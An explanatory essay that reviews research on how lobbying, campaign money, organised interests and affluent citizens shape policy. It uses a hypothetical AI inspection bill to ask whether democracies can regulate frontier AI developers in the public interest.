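# Whether democracies shaped by lobbying, media control and donations can govern AI in the public interest

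## What does it mean for influence to outweigh votes?

In a representative democracy, citizens elect lawmakers, who have a reason to do what citizens want if they hope to keep their seats. Lawmakers face other pressures too. Donors pay for campaigns, companies send experts to explain what a bill would do, media owners choose which stories to run, and governments of every party need business to invest. Political scientists have argued for decades about how much these pressures matter when they conflict with what voters want. The same argument now applies to artificial intelligence, which a few very rich companies build and legislatures are still deciding how to regulate.

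Suppose a bill would require every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) to let outside inspectors test each new model before release. Suppose also that 70% of voters favour the bill, while the industry opposes it and has a few hundred million dollars to spend. If the bill fails, money may well have outweighed votes, but it is also possible that the 70% barely cared, or that legislators honestly thought the inspectors would find nothing. If the bill passes, that wouldn't prove that the voters won, because some AI companies and donors spend money in favour of regulation. A safety law passed because of their spending would be no more democratic than any other law passed that way.

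### The routes to a law

Elections let voters replace officials, and the prospect of being replaced makes officials adjust their positions before anyone votes. Both effects depend on salience, the amount of attention voters pay to an issue. A legislator who goes against 70% of voters on an issue that none of them will remember at the next election loses no votes.

Donations pay for staff and advertising. They can help elect a candidate who already agrees with the donor or make a sitting official more willing to agree, and only the second comes close to buying a policy. Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021), in *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, point out that a company or union can also have influence without spending much if officeholders know that it follows the issue closely and could spend more when its interests are at risk.

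Lobbying means trying directly to persuade or inform legislators and officials, as distinct from spending on elections. Lobbyists often supply what a small legislative staff lacks, such as draft text or an engineer's view of what a rule would cost. They usually work for an organised interest, meaning a company, trade association, union or membership group that tries to influence policy.

Control of the media acts earlier in the process. The owner of a newspaper or online platform can affect which problems voters notice and what they believe about them, and so whether a poll finds 70% or 40% support for the inspection bill.

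The hardest route to observe is structural power, the influence that business has because governments depend on its investment, jobs or technology. A minister who fears that an AI developer will build its next data centre in another country may soften a rule without being asked, and no lobbying register or donation record would show that influence.

### What US law allows

Much of the evidence on money in politics comes from the United States, where the law treats contributions to a candidate differently from spending on the candidate's behalf. USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition* defines an independent expenditure as money spent on messages for or against a candidate without coordination with that candidate's campaign. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court decided that legislatures may limit contributions, because a contribution can be given in exchange for a favor, but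 may not limit overall spending in the same way.

*Citizens United v. FEC* (January 2010) extended that protection to corporations and unions. A non-profit corporation had made a film about Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate, and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it free within 30 days of primary elections. Federal law barred corporations from doing so. According to a summary by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers the law, the Court overruled an earlier decision that had let governments restrict corporate spending on the ground that great accumulated wealth distorts politics. It held that a speaker's wealth is no reason to limit political speech, and that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption". The Court left in place the ban on corporate contributions to candidates and the disclosure requirements.

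Two months later, a federal appeals court in Washington decided *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. SpeechNow was a group of individuals who wanted to pool their money for independent expenditures, but federal law capped what each could give to it. According to the FEC's summary, the court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can contributions to a group that only spends independently. It struck down the cap but upheld the registration and reporting rules. Campaign Legal Center's *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* identifies such groups as today's super PACs. A super PAC may raise and spend without limit as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. In general, a company can therefore give unlimited treasury money to a super PAC, though it cannot give any to a federal candidate.

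Both rulings still set the boundary, though lawyers are challenging it from both sides. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that political parties may spend without limit in coordination with their own candidates. Limits on contributions to candidates remain, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Invalidates Limits On Political Party Coordinated Expenditures*, and super PACs still may not coordinate with candidates, as Mondaq's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits On Coordinated Party Expenditures* explains. Maine has capped donations to super PACs at $5,000. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who helped to promote the cap, defends it in WLRN's *Legal scholar Lawrence Lessig on how a Maine law could topple Super PACs* (2026). He accepts that independent spending is free from limits but argues that a donation to a super PAC can still be part of a bribe, as prosecutors alleged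 in 2015 against Senator Robert Menendez, though they did not win a conviction. A federal appeals court in Boston heard the challenge to the cap in late July 2026, as Miller (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*.

Under these cases, the Court now accepts limits on campaign money only to prevent outright exchanges of dollars for political favours. It does not count access or ingratiation as corruption. Most of the influence that political scientists try to measure involves no such exchange, so a system can be free of corruption in the Court's sense while donors still have far more say than voters.

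### What steering a technology requires

A single vote on a bill is a small part of governing a technology. To govern it, the public has to notice a problem, decide what to do, enforce the decision, and correct the decision when it proves wrong. An opponent who blocks any one of these steps can make the others ineffective.

A case from Arizona shows most of this, though it doesn't involve AI. The Arizona Daily Star's *Appeals court upholds Arizona's anti-dark-money law* describes how several groups spent $10.7 million in 2014 to elect two members of the commission that sets electricity prices. Three years later the commission approved a 4.5% increase for the utility Arizona Public Service. The utility's parent company did not admit until 2019 that it had given $5.9 million to one group and $3.5 million to another. State law at the time required disclosure of which group bought an advertisement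 but not who funded the group, so voters in 2014 could not see the utility's involvement, which they might have objected to. In 2022, eight years after the election, voters approved by nearly three to one a law that makes big spenders trace their money to its original source, and a federal appeals court has upheld it.

Noticing is harder still with AI because the developer often holds the relevant facts, such as test results, near misses and what a model did inside the company's own network. Deciding is difficult because of status quo bias, the tendency of political systems with many decision points to leave policy unchanged. Supporters of the inspection bill must win in committee, in both chambers, at the executive's desk and in court, while opponents need to win at only one of these stages. This bias helps the industry while no rule exists, but once a rule is in force it helps the rule's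 supporters, even if the rule is bad. American states face a further hurdle called preemption, in which federal law replaces or blocks state law, so Congress can undo a decision that a state's voters have already won.

Enforcement requires a budget to keep inspectors who understand the models. It is also where regulatory capture happens, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Capture can leave the text of a law intact while the agency stops scrutinizing the industry closely. Correction tends to get harder the longer it is delayed. By the time a harm is plain, hospitals, employers and the government may depend on the product, and the developer's structural power has grown with every contract.

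### Whose idea of the public interest?

The public interest is what benefits the population as a whole. It can be judged by at least three standards: what majorities want, what they would want if they were well informed, and how well people actually fare. A policy can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Suppose a driverless taxi kills a cyclist, and 65% of the city's residents then want to ban driverless taxis. Suppose also that these taxis crash less often per mile than human drivers do, and that most residents would stop supporting the ban if they studied the figures. The majority's actual wish then conflicts with its informed wish. How people would fare is a separate question, because several thousand taxi drivers stand to lose their living, and a vote gives a rider's small convenience the same weight as a driver's livelihood. The city might do best to admit the taxis slowly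 and compensate the drivers, even though neither the actual nor the informed majority asked for that.

A lobbyist who defeats the ban in that city has overridden the voters but may have left them better off. A donor who pays for a popular safety law that turns out to protect nobody has supported what voters wanted without helping them. Evidence that influence outweighed votes is therefore not evidence that policy harmed the public, or the reverse.

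### Getting what you want without causing it

If the large developers also supported the inspection bill, perhaps because inspections would burden their smaller rivals more, and the bill passed, policy would match what 70% of voters want. This match is called congruence, whatever caused it. The result alone would not show whether the voters got the bill passed, the industry did, or either could have done so without the other.

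Responsiveness, a stricter standard, is the tendency of policy to change when a group's preferences change. Policy would be responsive to the public if, for example, the bill's chances would have dropped had public support fallen from 70% to 40%. Even then, public opinion might not have caused the drop, because the industry might have turned against the bill at the same time and legislators might have been responding to the industry.

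To remove that doubt researchers look for independent influence, the effect of one group's preferences on policy when the preferences of other groups are held constant. They collect many proposals and fit an equation of roughly this kind:

P = a + b₁V + b₂A + b₃G

P is the probability that a proposal becomes law. V is the share of average citizens in favour, A is the share of affluent citizens in favour, and G is the balance of organised interests for and against. In most of these studies, "affluent" means people near the 90th income percentile, who stand in for the rich because surveys reach too few very rich people. The number b₁ is the independent influence of average citizens, meaning how much P changes when V rises by one point while A and G stay the same.

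Congruence and independent influence can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose average and affluent citizens agree on 90 out of 100 proposals, and the government does what both want. On the other ten, it sides with the affluent every time. Average citizens get their way in 90% of cases but have no independent influence. It is debatable whether they should mind, since they mostly get the policies they want, but only as long as affluent citizens want them too.

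The method has limitations, and they do not all bias the results in the same direction. When average and affluent citizens agree on nearly everything, the estimate is imprecise because it depends on the few cases where they disagree. If an industry's advertising changed voters' minds before they were polled, the method counts some of the industry's influence as the voters' own. The data also omit rules that nobody proposed for fear of driving investment away.

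### Four theories of who governs

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page grouped the main theories of American policymaking into four types, each of which implies a different pattern in those coefficients.

Majoritarian electoral democracy is the textbook account. Voters can be ordered from those who want no inspections to those who want the strictest. Of two candidates, the one closer to the middle voter wins, so both move toward the middle. If politics works this way, average citizens have strong independent influence, while affluent people and organised interests have little once the public's views are held constant. The inspection bill with 70% support should then pass over the industry's objections.

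According to the theory of economic-elite domination, policy follows the wishes of people with high incomes or great wealth, who donate, own firms and socialize with officials. If so, average citizens should have almost no influence, and whether a bill passes should depend on what rich people think of it. Survey data can test this only crudely, because someone at the 90th percentile of income is more likely to be a well-paid engineer than the owner of an AI company.

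The other two accounts put organised interests at the centre but differ on whom those interests represent. Majoritarian pluralism holds that groups of all kinds compete for influence, that any large body of citizens with a grievance can form a group or threaten to, and that the resulting policy is close to what most people want. Under this theory, the bill passes if its supporters organise. A low figure for average citizens' own influence would not refute the theory, because their wishes would reach officials through unions, churches and consumer associations. But the theory does require these mass-membership groups to have real influence, and all groups taken together to lean the same way as the public.

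In biased pluralism, organised groups also compete over policy, but business and the professions are over-represented among them, partly because a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large public in which each person has little at stake. Business groups should then have more influence than mass-membership groups, so the industry would win on the inspection bill. The overall balance of organised interests should bear little relation to majority opinion, or run against it.

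The theories can all be partly true, or different theories can be true of different issues. For example, voters may get their way on the few issues they follow closely but not on the rest. When Gilens and Page tested the theories, their results favoured elite domination and biased pluralism, but other political scientists have disputed this finding.

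## Does policy follow the majority, the affluent or organised interests?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page ran their test on 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured or opposed a particular change in federal policy. Researchers checked whether the government made each change within the next four years. It did in 588 cases, about a third.

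Gilens and Page estimated the share of people in favour of each proposal at the 50th income percentile, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th, to represent the affluent. For organised interests, they started with *Fortune* magazine's "Power 25" lists of influential lobbies, added business groups that they thought were missing, and worked out whether these groups, on balance, leaned for or against each proposal.

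Each of the three measures predicts policy when tested alone, with coefficients of 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for organised interests. When all three are included in one equation, the coefficients for the affluent and organised interests fall slightly, to 0.76 and 0.56. The coefficient for average citizens drops to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

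These coefficients predict that the government adopts a policy change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people favour it, and about 45% of the time when four in five do. The predicted rate rises from about 16% when organised interests are strongly opposed to about 47% when they are strongly in favour. It barely changes with the level of support among average citizens. Gilens and Page concluded that the majoritarian theory had failed and that ordinary people get what they want mainly when the affluent want it too.

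Two of the results fit poorly with the "oligarchy" headlines that followed. The equation's R-squared is 0.074, so the three measures together account for about 7% of the variation in outcomes. A low R-squared doesn't make the coefficients wrong, but it is hard to say that the affluent dominate policy when more than 90% of the variation is unexplained. The government also made 23% of the changes that neither income group favoured.

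Gilens and Page found a much larger coefficient for business groups than for mass-membership groups, which fits biased pluralism. Once they adjusted for the number of groups of each kind, however, the two kinds had roughly equal influence. Business had more weight because the list contained more business groups. That may accurately reflect Washington, but it also depends on which groups were chosen for the list.

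### Why the groups are hard to separate

Average and affluent Americans mostly like the same proposals. In the raw data, their levels of support have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that either could be predicted perfectly from the other. Finding the separate effect of the affluent requires proposals that they like more than average citizens' support would predict. But only about 12% of the variation in either group's support is unexplained by the other's (1 − r², where r is the correlation). The margin of error on each group's effect is therefore about 2.9 times what it would be if the two groups' opinions were unrelated.

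If chance pushes the estimate for the affluent up, it also tends to push the estimate for average citizens down, because researchers can estimate the combined effect of the two groups fairly well while the split between them remains uncertain.

Some of the 0.94 correlation comes from the surveys themselves. Both groups answered the same question in the same poll, so a leading phrase would shift both groups' answers in the same direction. Gilens and Page used 116 sets of similar questions asked in the same year to estimate that this shared error produced 17% of the observed correlation. Removing it lowers the correlation to 0.78. The two groups then don't share 39% of the variation in their answers, and the remaining correlation inflates the margin of error less, by a factor of about 1.6. But the famous result now depends on this correction, because they report that an ordinary regression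 on the uncorrected figures gives implausible answers.

Omar Bashir, a political scientist then at Princeton, tested the procedure on simulated data. He generated three variables with the same correlations as the corrected ones, chose each group's "true" influence, and used these to produce outcomes. He then checked whether the regression recovered the influence he had chosen. He kept the affluent coefficient at 0.76. When he set the coefficient for average citizens at about 0.4, more than half the affluent figure, the regression estimated it as essentially zero in over 20% of trials. This still happened in more than 10% of trials when he set it at 0.56, the figure reported for organised interests. The problem disappeared when the variables were less correlated.

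In *Simulating representation*, Gilens (2016) replied that a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the real data and re-estimates the equation, gave almost exactly the standard errors that he and Page had published. This is a good answer to the charge that they understated random error, but a weaker one to doubts about the correction, because resampling the same surveys can't show whether 17% was the right amount to remove.

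In 2011 James Stimson raised the further worry that poorer people tend to follow politics less closely, so surveys measure their preferences with more random error. When one equation includes two highly correlated variables, the better-measured one tends to get most of the estimated effect. The affluent could therefore appear to have all the influence even if officials responded to everyone equally.

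### Who wins when they disagree

A simpler approach is to count how often each group got its way on proposals where average and affluent citizens took opposite sides. Bashir found 185 such proposals, and average citizens got the outcome they preferred in 47% of them. Elkjær and Klitgaard report in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* that Branham, Soroka and Wlezien did a similar count on Gilens's data and found opposed majorities in about one case in ten, with the affluent winning 53% to 47%. By this count, Gilens and Page exaggerated when they wrote that average citizens "generally lose" such disagreements.

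A group with no influence can still win nearly half the time, so neither side has to be mistaken. The following invented set of 1,000 proposals shows how this can happen.

| Who favours the change | Proposals | Adopted | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 450 | 180 | 40% |
| Only the affluent | 70 | 28 | 40% |
| Only average citizens | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Neither group | 450 | 90 | 20% |

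In this table, average citizens have no independent influence. A change has a 40% chance of being adopted if the affluent favour it and a 20% chance if they oppose it, whether or not average citizens agree. In the 100 disagreements, the affluent get 28 changes that only they wanted and block 24 that only average citizens wanted, so they win 52 and average citizens win 48. Over all 1,000 proposals, the affluent get their way 59.2% of the time and average citizens 58.8%.

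Average citizens win this often because most proposals fail, whoever supports them. In 42 of their 48 wins, they opposed a change and it wasn't adopted. In the real data, too, average citizens were more likely than the affluent to prefer the status quo when the two disagreed. An even split of wins therefore doesn't show that the two groups have equal influence.

The table also shows how little evidence supports the claim of zero influence. Changing ten outcomes out of 1,000 would have given the two groups equal influence. If seven fewer of the changes wanted only by the affluent had passed, and three more of those wanted only by average citizens, both adoption rates would have been 30%. The real regression uses more information, because it includes each group's percentage of support rather than just which side its majority was on, but it has the same basic problem.

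### Is it enough to agree with the affluent?

The political scientist Peter Enns argued in 2015 that the overlap in preferences deserves more weight than Gilens gave it. Even when income groups differ in how strongly they support a proposal, they tend to rank proposals in the same order. A government that followed the affluent would therefore give the middle much of what it wanted, and Enns thought this might explain why middle-income voters do not revolt. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, objected to treating this overlap as representation. In the same exchange he called it a "pale, counterfeit, simulacrum of democracy" and doubted that policy matched middle-class wishes often enough to leave people satisfied. Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that he had never claimed middle-income voters were consistently satisfied, and agreed that relying on coincidence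 was worrying.

The two papers were closer than their titles suggest. Both accepted that median-income and affluent Americans fairly often get the policies they favour. The remaining disagreement was partly about degree and partly about values, namely how much people should mind getting what they want only when the affluent want it too.

### The dispute since 2020

In 2020 Jarron Bowman tried to settle the matter by repeating the analysis with many different definitions of disagreement and policy change. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) summarises his results: the preferences of the wealthy significantly affected whether a policy was adopted, while those of the middle class and the poor did not have the same effect. But Bowman also found that win rates varied greatly with the definition of disagreement, so the 53–47 count is less reliable than it looks.

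Elkjær and Klitgaard examined 1,163 estimates from 25 studies and found that the results depend heavily on the choice of model. The most extreme result in the literature is that policy moves toward what the rich want and away from what the poor want. The probability of this result was 8% when researchers put each income group in a separate equation and 59% when they put several groups in one equation. The choice of model had less effect on the comparison between the rich and the middle. The rich were better represented in 61% of cases with separate equations and 82% with joint ones. The finding that the rich are better represented therefore doesn't depend on using a joint equation, though stronger versions of it mostly do.

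*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) is the newest challenge. It concerns another method, which Gilens used in his earlier work and most of the European studies copied. To get around the overlap in preferences, Gilens kept only proposals on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. On these proposals, policy seemed to respond only to the affluent.

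Enns argues that this step creates Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. In a made-up example, the affluent like one set of proposals 20 points more than the poor do, and the adoption rate rises from 35% to 45% as support among the poor goes from 30% to 50%. The affluent like a second set 20 points less than the poor do, and the adoption rate rises from 25% to 35% as support among the poor goes from 50% to 70%. When the two sets are combined, the adoption rate is 35% at 30% support, 35% at 50% (the average of 45% and 25%) and 35% at 70%, so support from the poor seems to make no difference, even though adoption rises with it in each set.

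This is a problem for the method, but the example doesn't show that the poor have influence either. A government that listened only to the affluent would produce the same numbers, because adoption in the example rises steadily with affluent support and the poor's views move with it. Enns accepts a version of this point. His simulations show that failing to find unequal responsiveness doesn't prove that responsiveness is equal, and he concludes that Gilens's data can't show which income group policy responds to.

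In the actual data, proposals with the same level of affluent support were also more likely to pass if the affluent liked them more than the poor did. Neither story explains this well. If officials followed only the affluent, the views of the poor should have made no difference, and if they followed everyone, greater support from the poor should have made a proposal more likely to pass.

Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”*, suggested to Enns that this feature "sounds pretty close" to what people had always taken from Gilens, that the affluent have an advantage. Enns replied that officials don't have detailed figures on the gap between income groups and that it would be absurd for them to legislate by it, so there must be another explanation. He may be right, but until someone identifies that explanation, an advantage for the affluent remains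 possible. Gelman, a statistician, offers a possible explanation from his earlier work on American elections, which found that differences between Republican and Democratic states track the views of their richer voters more closely than those of their poorer ones. Officials' positions could therefore match richer voters' views without officials giving those voters special attention.

Enns analysed the public as a whole rather than by income group and found that policy change reflected public preferences, even after accounting for the positions of business and mass-membership groups. This is evidence against the idea that only organised interests influence policy. It can't show that middle-income people have independent influence, because the public as a whole includes the affluent.

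Some American studies avoid survey gaps. Brunner, Ross and Washington compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with referendum votes on the same proposals in rich and poor neighbourhoods. They did not find that people with lower incomes were less well represented.

Gelman and Enns both point out that the 90th percentile of income, which nearly all of this work relies on, isn't rich. In 2022 it meant a family income of just over $155,000, which Enns notes is what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Page and Gilens suspect that much of the influence they detected belongs to a far smaller group of multimillionaires and billionaires, but they can't test this with their data. The data also end in 2002, eight years before *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*, so they don't cover super PACs.

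### Countries with less private money in politics

If campaign money were the main reason policy favours the affluent, policy should favour them less where campaigns rely less on private money. Researchers have applied Gilens's approach in Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway, where incomes are more equal than in the United States, unions are stronger, and campaigns are cheaper and largely publicly funded.

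Norway is perhaps the hardest test for the idea that policy follows the affluent because of money in politics. Its parties get about two-thirds of their funds from public subsidies, it bans political advertising on television, and the median wealth of its members of parliament is zero, according to tax records. Ruben Mathisen collected Norwegian opinion on 603 proposals from 1966 to 2014 and used 397 of them for his main comparison with the United States. On proposals where the affluent and the poor differed by more than 10 points, the chance of adoption rose from 13% to 59% as support among the affluent went from low to high. For the poor it rose from 28% to 33%, a difference that could be due to chance. The middle class did no better than the poor. The gap was no smaller on issues that got more attention, which is slight evidence against the idea that attention restores voters' power.

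In Norway, unlike in the United States, the preferences of both the poor and the affluent mattered for economic policy. Education also counted for more than income. Policy tended to match the views of highly educated people with low incomes, but not those of people with high incomes and little education. Gilens had found the opposite pattern in the United States.

Researchers pooled nearly 2,000 proposals from the four countries and found that policy was about half as strongly associated with middle-income support as with high-income support, and about a quarter as strongly associated with low-income support. On proposals where the groups clearly differed, the middle and the poor seemed to have no influence, but that finding relies on selecting proposals by the gap between groups, which Enns criticises. The separate equations avoid that flaw but can't isolate independent influence.

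The pooled data suggest that elections can make a difference. In the countries with data from before 1998, left-wing governments in that period were about as responsive to low- and middle-income people as to the affluent on economic and welfare policy, while right-wing governments mainly followed the affluent. After 1998 this difference disappeared. One plausible reason is that left-wing parties moved toward the centre in the 1990s. However, the samples are small once divided by period and policy area.

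Persson and Sundell studied about 3,000 proposals in thirty European countries between 1978 and 2017. They measured congruence rather than independent influence. A group's congruence on a proposal was the percentage of the group in favour if the government adopted the change, and the percentage opposed if it did not. Average congruence was 53.7% for the poorest fifth, 55.1% for the middle three-fifths and 57.1% for the richest fifth. The gap is small, but the rich were ahead of the poor in 92% of the years covered. When Persson and Sundell instead counted how often a majority of each group got its way, the middle came out ahead of the rich, at 51% to 48%, and the poor were still last at 40%.

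They also tested four common explanations for the gap between rich and poor, namely income inequality, weak campaign finance rules, low union membership and low voter turnout. None had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. The campaign finance test was too narrow to show that campaign finance doesn't matter. It used experts' ratings, from 0 to 4, of whether a country required disclosure of donations, and did not cover limits on donations, public funding or the amount of money spent. The analysis also compared each country with itself over time, so a country whose rules hardly changed contributed little to the result.

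The estimate is also imprecise. Taken at face value, the 95% range is consistent with a move from no disclosure to full disclosure shrinking the 3.4-point gap by almost 3 percentage points, but also with it widening the gap. The European evidence does show that a gap can appear without large private donations on the American scale, though such donations could still add to the gap in the United States.

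### Explanations other than money

The gap may come from legislators' own backgrounds. Members of parliament in these countries are mostly university-educated professionals with incomes well above average, and several studies find that politicians judge the opinions of affluent citizens more accurately than those of poor ones. A legislator who has never rented a flat on a low wage may not notice how a housing bill would affect people who have. Mathisen's finding about education fits this explanation, since Norway's politicians are highly educated but not especially wealthy.

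The gap in responsiveness is about as large in countries where most people vote as it is in the United States. Lower turnout among poorer people may therefore not explain it, even though politicians have little to fear from people who don't vote. Elkjær and Klitgaard cite a study by Peters and Ensink in which low turnout went with more unequal responsiveness, but responsiveness was unequal only when turnout fell below 40%, which never happened in the countries studied.

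Structural power could also produce the pattern, if high earners' views are closer to investors' interests than other people's are. But then the gap should be widest on economic policy, and the pooled data from the four countries do not show that. In Norway, the gap was narrower on economic policy than on other issues.

The opinions of affluent people could also predict policy without influencing it. Affluent people follow political news more closely, so they may learn from politicians which proposals are realistic and lose interest in the rest. Elkjær found a pattern in Denmark much like the American one and attributed it to affluent Danes being better informed, with preferences closer to standard economic policy. He and Torben Iversen also studied social spending in 21 democracies. Year-to-year changes seemed to follow the wishes of the rich, but the long-run level of spending followed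 those of the middle class.

Status quo bias can also create part of the gap. In Persson and Sundell's data, the poor were more favourable to change than the rich, with average support of 51.3% against 48.0%. If three in ten proposals passed at random, the rich would get the outcome they preferred 1.3 percentage points more often than the poor, without having any influence, because most proposals would fail. This can't explain the whole gap, since average support for change hardly differed between income groups in the German, Dutch and Norwegian data, and in the American data the bias favours average citizens.

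### How far the evidence goes

Researchers broadly agree that policy corresponds to some degree with what every income group wants, because the groups want much the same things. Most analyses find that policy matches the preferences of better-off people more closely than those of the poor, in Europe as well as the United States. The positions of organised interests predict American policy even when the views of both income groups are held constant. Researchers disagree about how large an advantage the affluent have over people in the middle, and about whether it comes from influence or only appears to.

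The claim that average citizens have no influence goes well beyond this. A coefficient of 0.03 means that Gilens and Page could not detect a separate effect. In their data, average and affluent citizens rarely disagree, and the result depends on a correction for survey error. The coefficient is also an average over 1,779 proposals, so it could hide real influence on some of them. It also leaves out any influence voters had before a proposal reached the survey stage. A politician who never introduces a bill because it would cost her the next election has responded to voters, but if no pollster asks about the bill, it does not appear in the data. Rules that nobody proposed for fear of losing investment are missing too.

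The opposite conclusion, that average citizens have as much say as the affluent, is no better supported. In Gilens and Page's data, the government adopted 47% of the proposals that 80% of median-income Americans favoured, and 52% of those that the affluent favoured by the same margin. With 70% support, the bill in the inspection example might pass but would more likely fail.

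## Why can a small organised group defeat a large majority?

Suppose the inspection bill would cost one AI company $100 million and bring 100 million citizens benefits worth $2 each. The public would gain $200 million, twice what the company would lose, so the bill ought to pass if each side fought in proportion to its total stake. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) explained why the public usually fights much less hard than that.

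Suppose a bill would cost one company $100 million and give 100 million citizens $2 each. Suppose also that a $10 million campaign by either side shifts the bill's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, with every dollar contributing equally. Each dollar the company spends then cuts the chance of its $100 million loss by one in 50 million, which is worth $2 to the company. A dollar spent supporting the bill is worth $4 to the public as a whole, but the citizen who gives it personally gains only about four millionths of a cent from it, and if the bill passes she gets her $2 whether or not she gave anything.

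Economists call this the free-rider problem. It can arise even when citizens are neither lazy nor confused, and Olson insisted that it arises even when everyone in a group agrees on the goal and how to reach it. But it does tend to leave people uninformed, because reading the bill might take an hour and most people value an hour at more than $2.

### Which groups organise

Olson sorted groups by whether any member has a reason to help provide a benefit they all share. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains so much that it would provide the shared benefit alone. An "intermediate" group has no such member, but it is small enough for members to notice who isn't contributing, so it may or may not act. A "latent" group is too large for members to notice who isn't. It acts only if its members face "selective incentives", meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether each person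 contributes.

For this reason Olson thought that the lobbies of large groups were mostly by-products of some other service. American farmers who joined a county Farm Bureau, for example, received technical publications and priority help from an adviser the government paid to teach better farming. This gave them a reason to pay their dues even if they did not care about politics, and the county bureaus grew into a national federation.

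Most industries don't need such a device because they contain few firms. Olson cites the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who counted 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 of which had fewer than 20 members. Similarly, only a handful of companies train frontier AI models.

This advantage belongs to single industries. Business as a whole is what Olson called a latent group, and it has as much trouble organising as consumers do. He observed that particular industries won tariffs and tax loopholes while business in general failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare laws. AI developers should therefore do better in a narrow dispute over inspections than in a broad one that brings in unions and other industries.

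Olson's argument is weakest for causes that people support out of conviction. He conceded that his theory was not particularly useful for studying religious and philanthropic groups. Someone who believes that AI endangers her children won't calculate her share of the benefit before acting. A very rich person with the same belief might pay for the whole campaign, which in effect turns a latent group into a privileged one. The donor then decides what the public's advocate asks for.

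### What industries want from the state

The Chicago economist George Stigler applied this thinking to regulators. ProMarket (2021) notes that he concluded from Olson's work that a compact group of producers would organise more successfully than consumers. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He treated rules that really hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions.

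Stigler thought that a strong industry would usually prefer the state to keep rivals out, hold back substitute products or fix prices rather than pay it a subsidy, because new firms would enter to claim a share of the money. His main example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost the country $5 billion or more a year. Half that sum in cash might have suited the refiners just as well, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery.

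Stigler thought voters would reject such a scheme in an informed referendum, but they rarely get one. Instead, they elect a representative to decide hundreds of issues, most of which voters know little about. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies. He can't offset their opposition with support from everyone who dislikes oil quotas, farm subsidies or unnecessary navy shipyards, because few of those people will vote on those issues.

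Stigler's own evidence was modest. In line with his theory, American states in the early 1930s tended to set stricter weight limits on trucks where railways carried freight over short distances and so faced the most competition from trucks. He also predicted that states would license an occupation earlier if it was larger and more concentrated in cities. He tested this on 11 occupations, and more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant.

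Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, defends a less absolute version. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports his point that rules can improve health or safety on balance and still protect large firms, which can afford drug trials or bank paperwork more easily than small rivals. An inspection law might likewise make AI models safer while keeping out new developers. A large developer's support for the bill therefore doesn't show that the bill is bad for the public, but it is a good reason to ask who could afford the inspections.

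The advantage doesn't always go to the largest firms. Stigler found that under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest could import only 3.8%. He thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market.

### The price of a favour

Stigler's theory can't easily tell us when an industry will lose. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, built a model that can, by giving influence a price. They assumed that a government cares about two things:

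G = C + aW

C is the total that organised groups contribute to politicians, and W is the welfare of the whole population, measured in dollars. The number a is how many dollars of contributions the government would give up for one more dollar of public welfare.

Each organised group tells the government how much it will contribute under each possible policy, up to what that policy is worth to its members. The government values a dollar of public welfare at a and a dollar of contributions at 1. It therefore acts as if organised groups had a weight of 1 + a and everyone else had a weight of a, because any dollar gained adds to public welfare, but only an organised group could also contribute that dollar to the government.

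Suppose a rule would cost organised firms $10 million and give the unorganised public $12 million. It passes if 12a is greater than 10(1 + a), which means a must exceed 5. If a is 3, the government values the $2 million gain in total welfare as highly as $6 million in contributions. The firms will offer slightly more than $6 million to stop the rule, because it would cost them $10 million. If a is 8, they would have to offer more than $16 million, so they let the rule pass.

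If the public were organised too, both sides would have a weight of 1 + a and the rule would pass for any a. So in this model the public can lose only if the government values contributions and some people have no one offering contributions on their behalf.

Economists have tested the model mostly on trade policy, because trade barriers vary measurably between industries. In *Protection for Sale*, Goldberg and Maggi (1999) studied quotas and other nontariff barriers across American manufacturing in 1983. The pattern broadly fitted the model, but the government appeared to give welfare a weight of about 0.98 and contributions only 0.02, so *a*, the ratio of the two, was roughly 49. Usree Bandyopadhyay and Kishore Gawande tested the model separately and, according to Goldberg and Maggi, reached similar conclusions.

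These numbers would surprise anyone who thinks that industries buy policy. If a is 49, a rule that costs organised firms $10 million would pass as long as it gave everyone else more than about $10.2 million. Dutoit, Grether and Olarreaga used a different method on Indian data and found that the government gave contributions a third of the weight it gave welfare, so a was about 3. The same rule would need to give everyone else more than about $13.3 million to pass. They considered their result more plausible than the American estimates.

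Goldberg and Maggi attribute their high estimate of a, the weight the government puts on welfare, to low American trade barriers. Their measure of how far barriers covered an industry's imports averaged 0.13 out of 1, and the model fits barriers that low only if the government cares a lot about welfare. But nobody observes a directly, so the estimate depends on what the model includes. If barriers stayed low because other industries needed cheap imports and lobbied for them, for example, a model that leaves out their lobbying could overestimate a.

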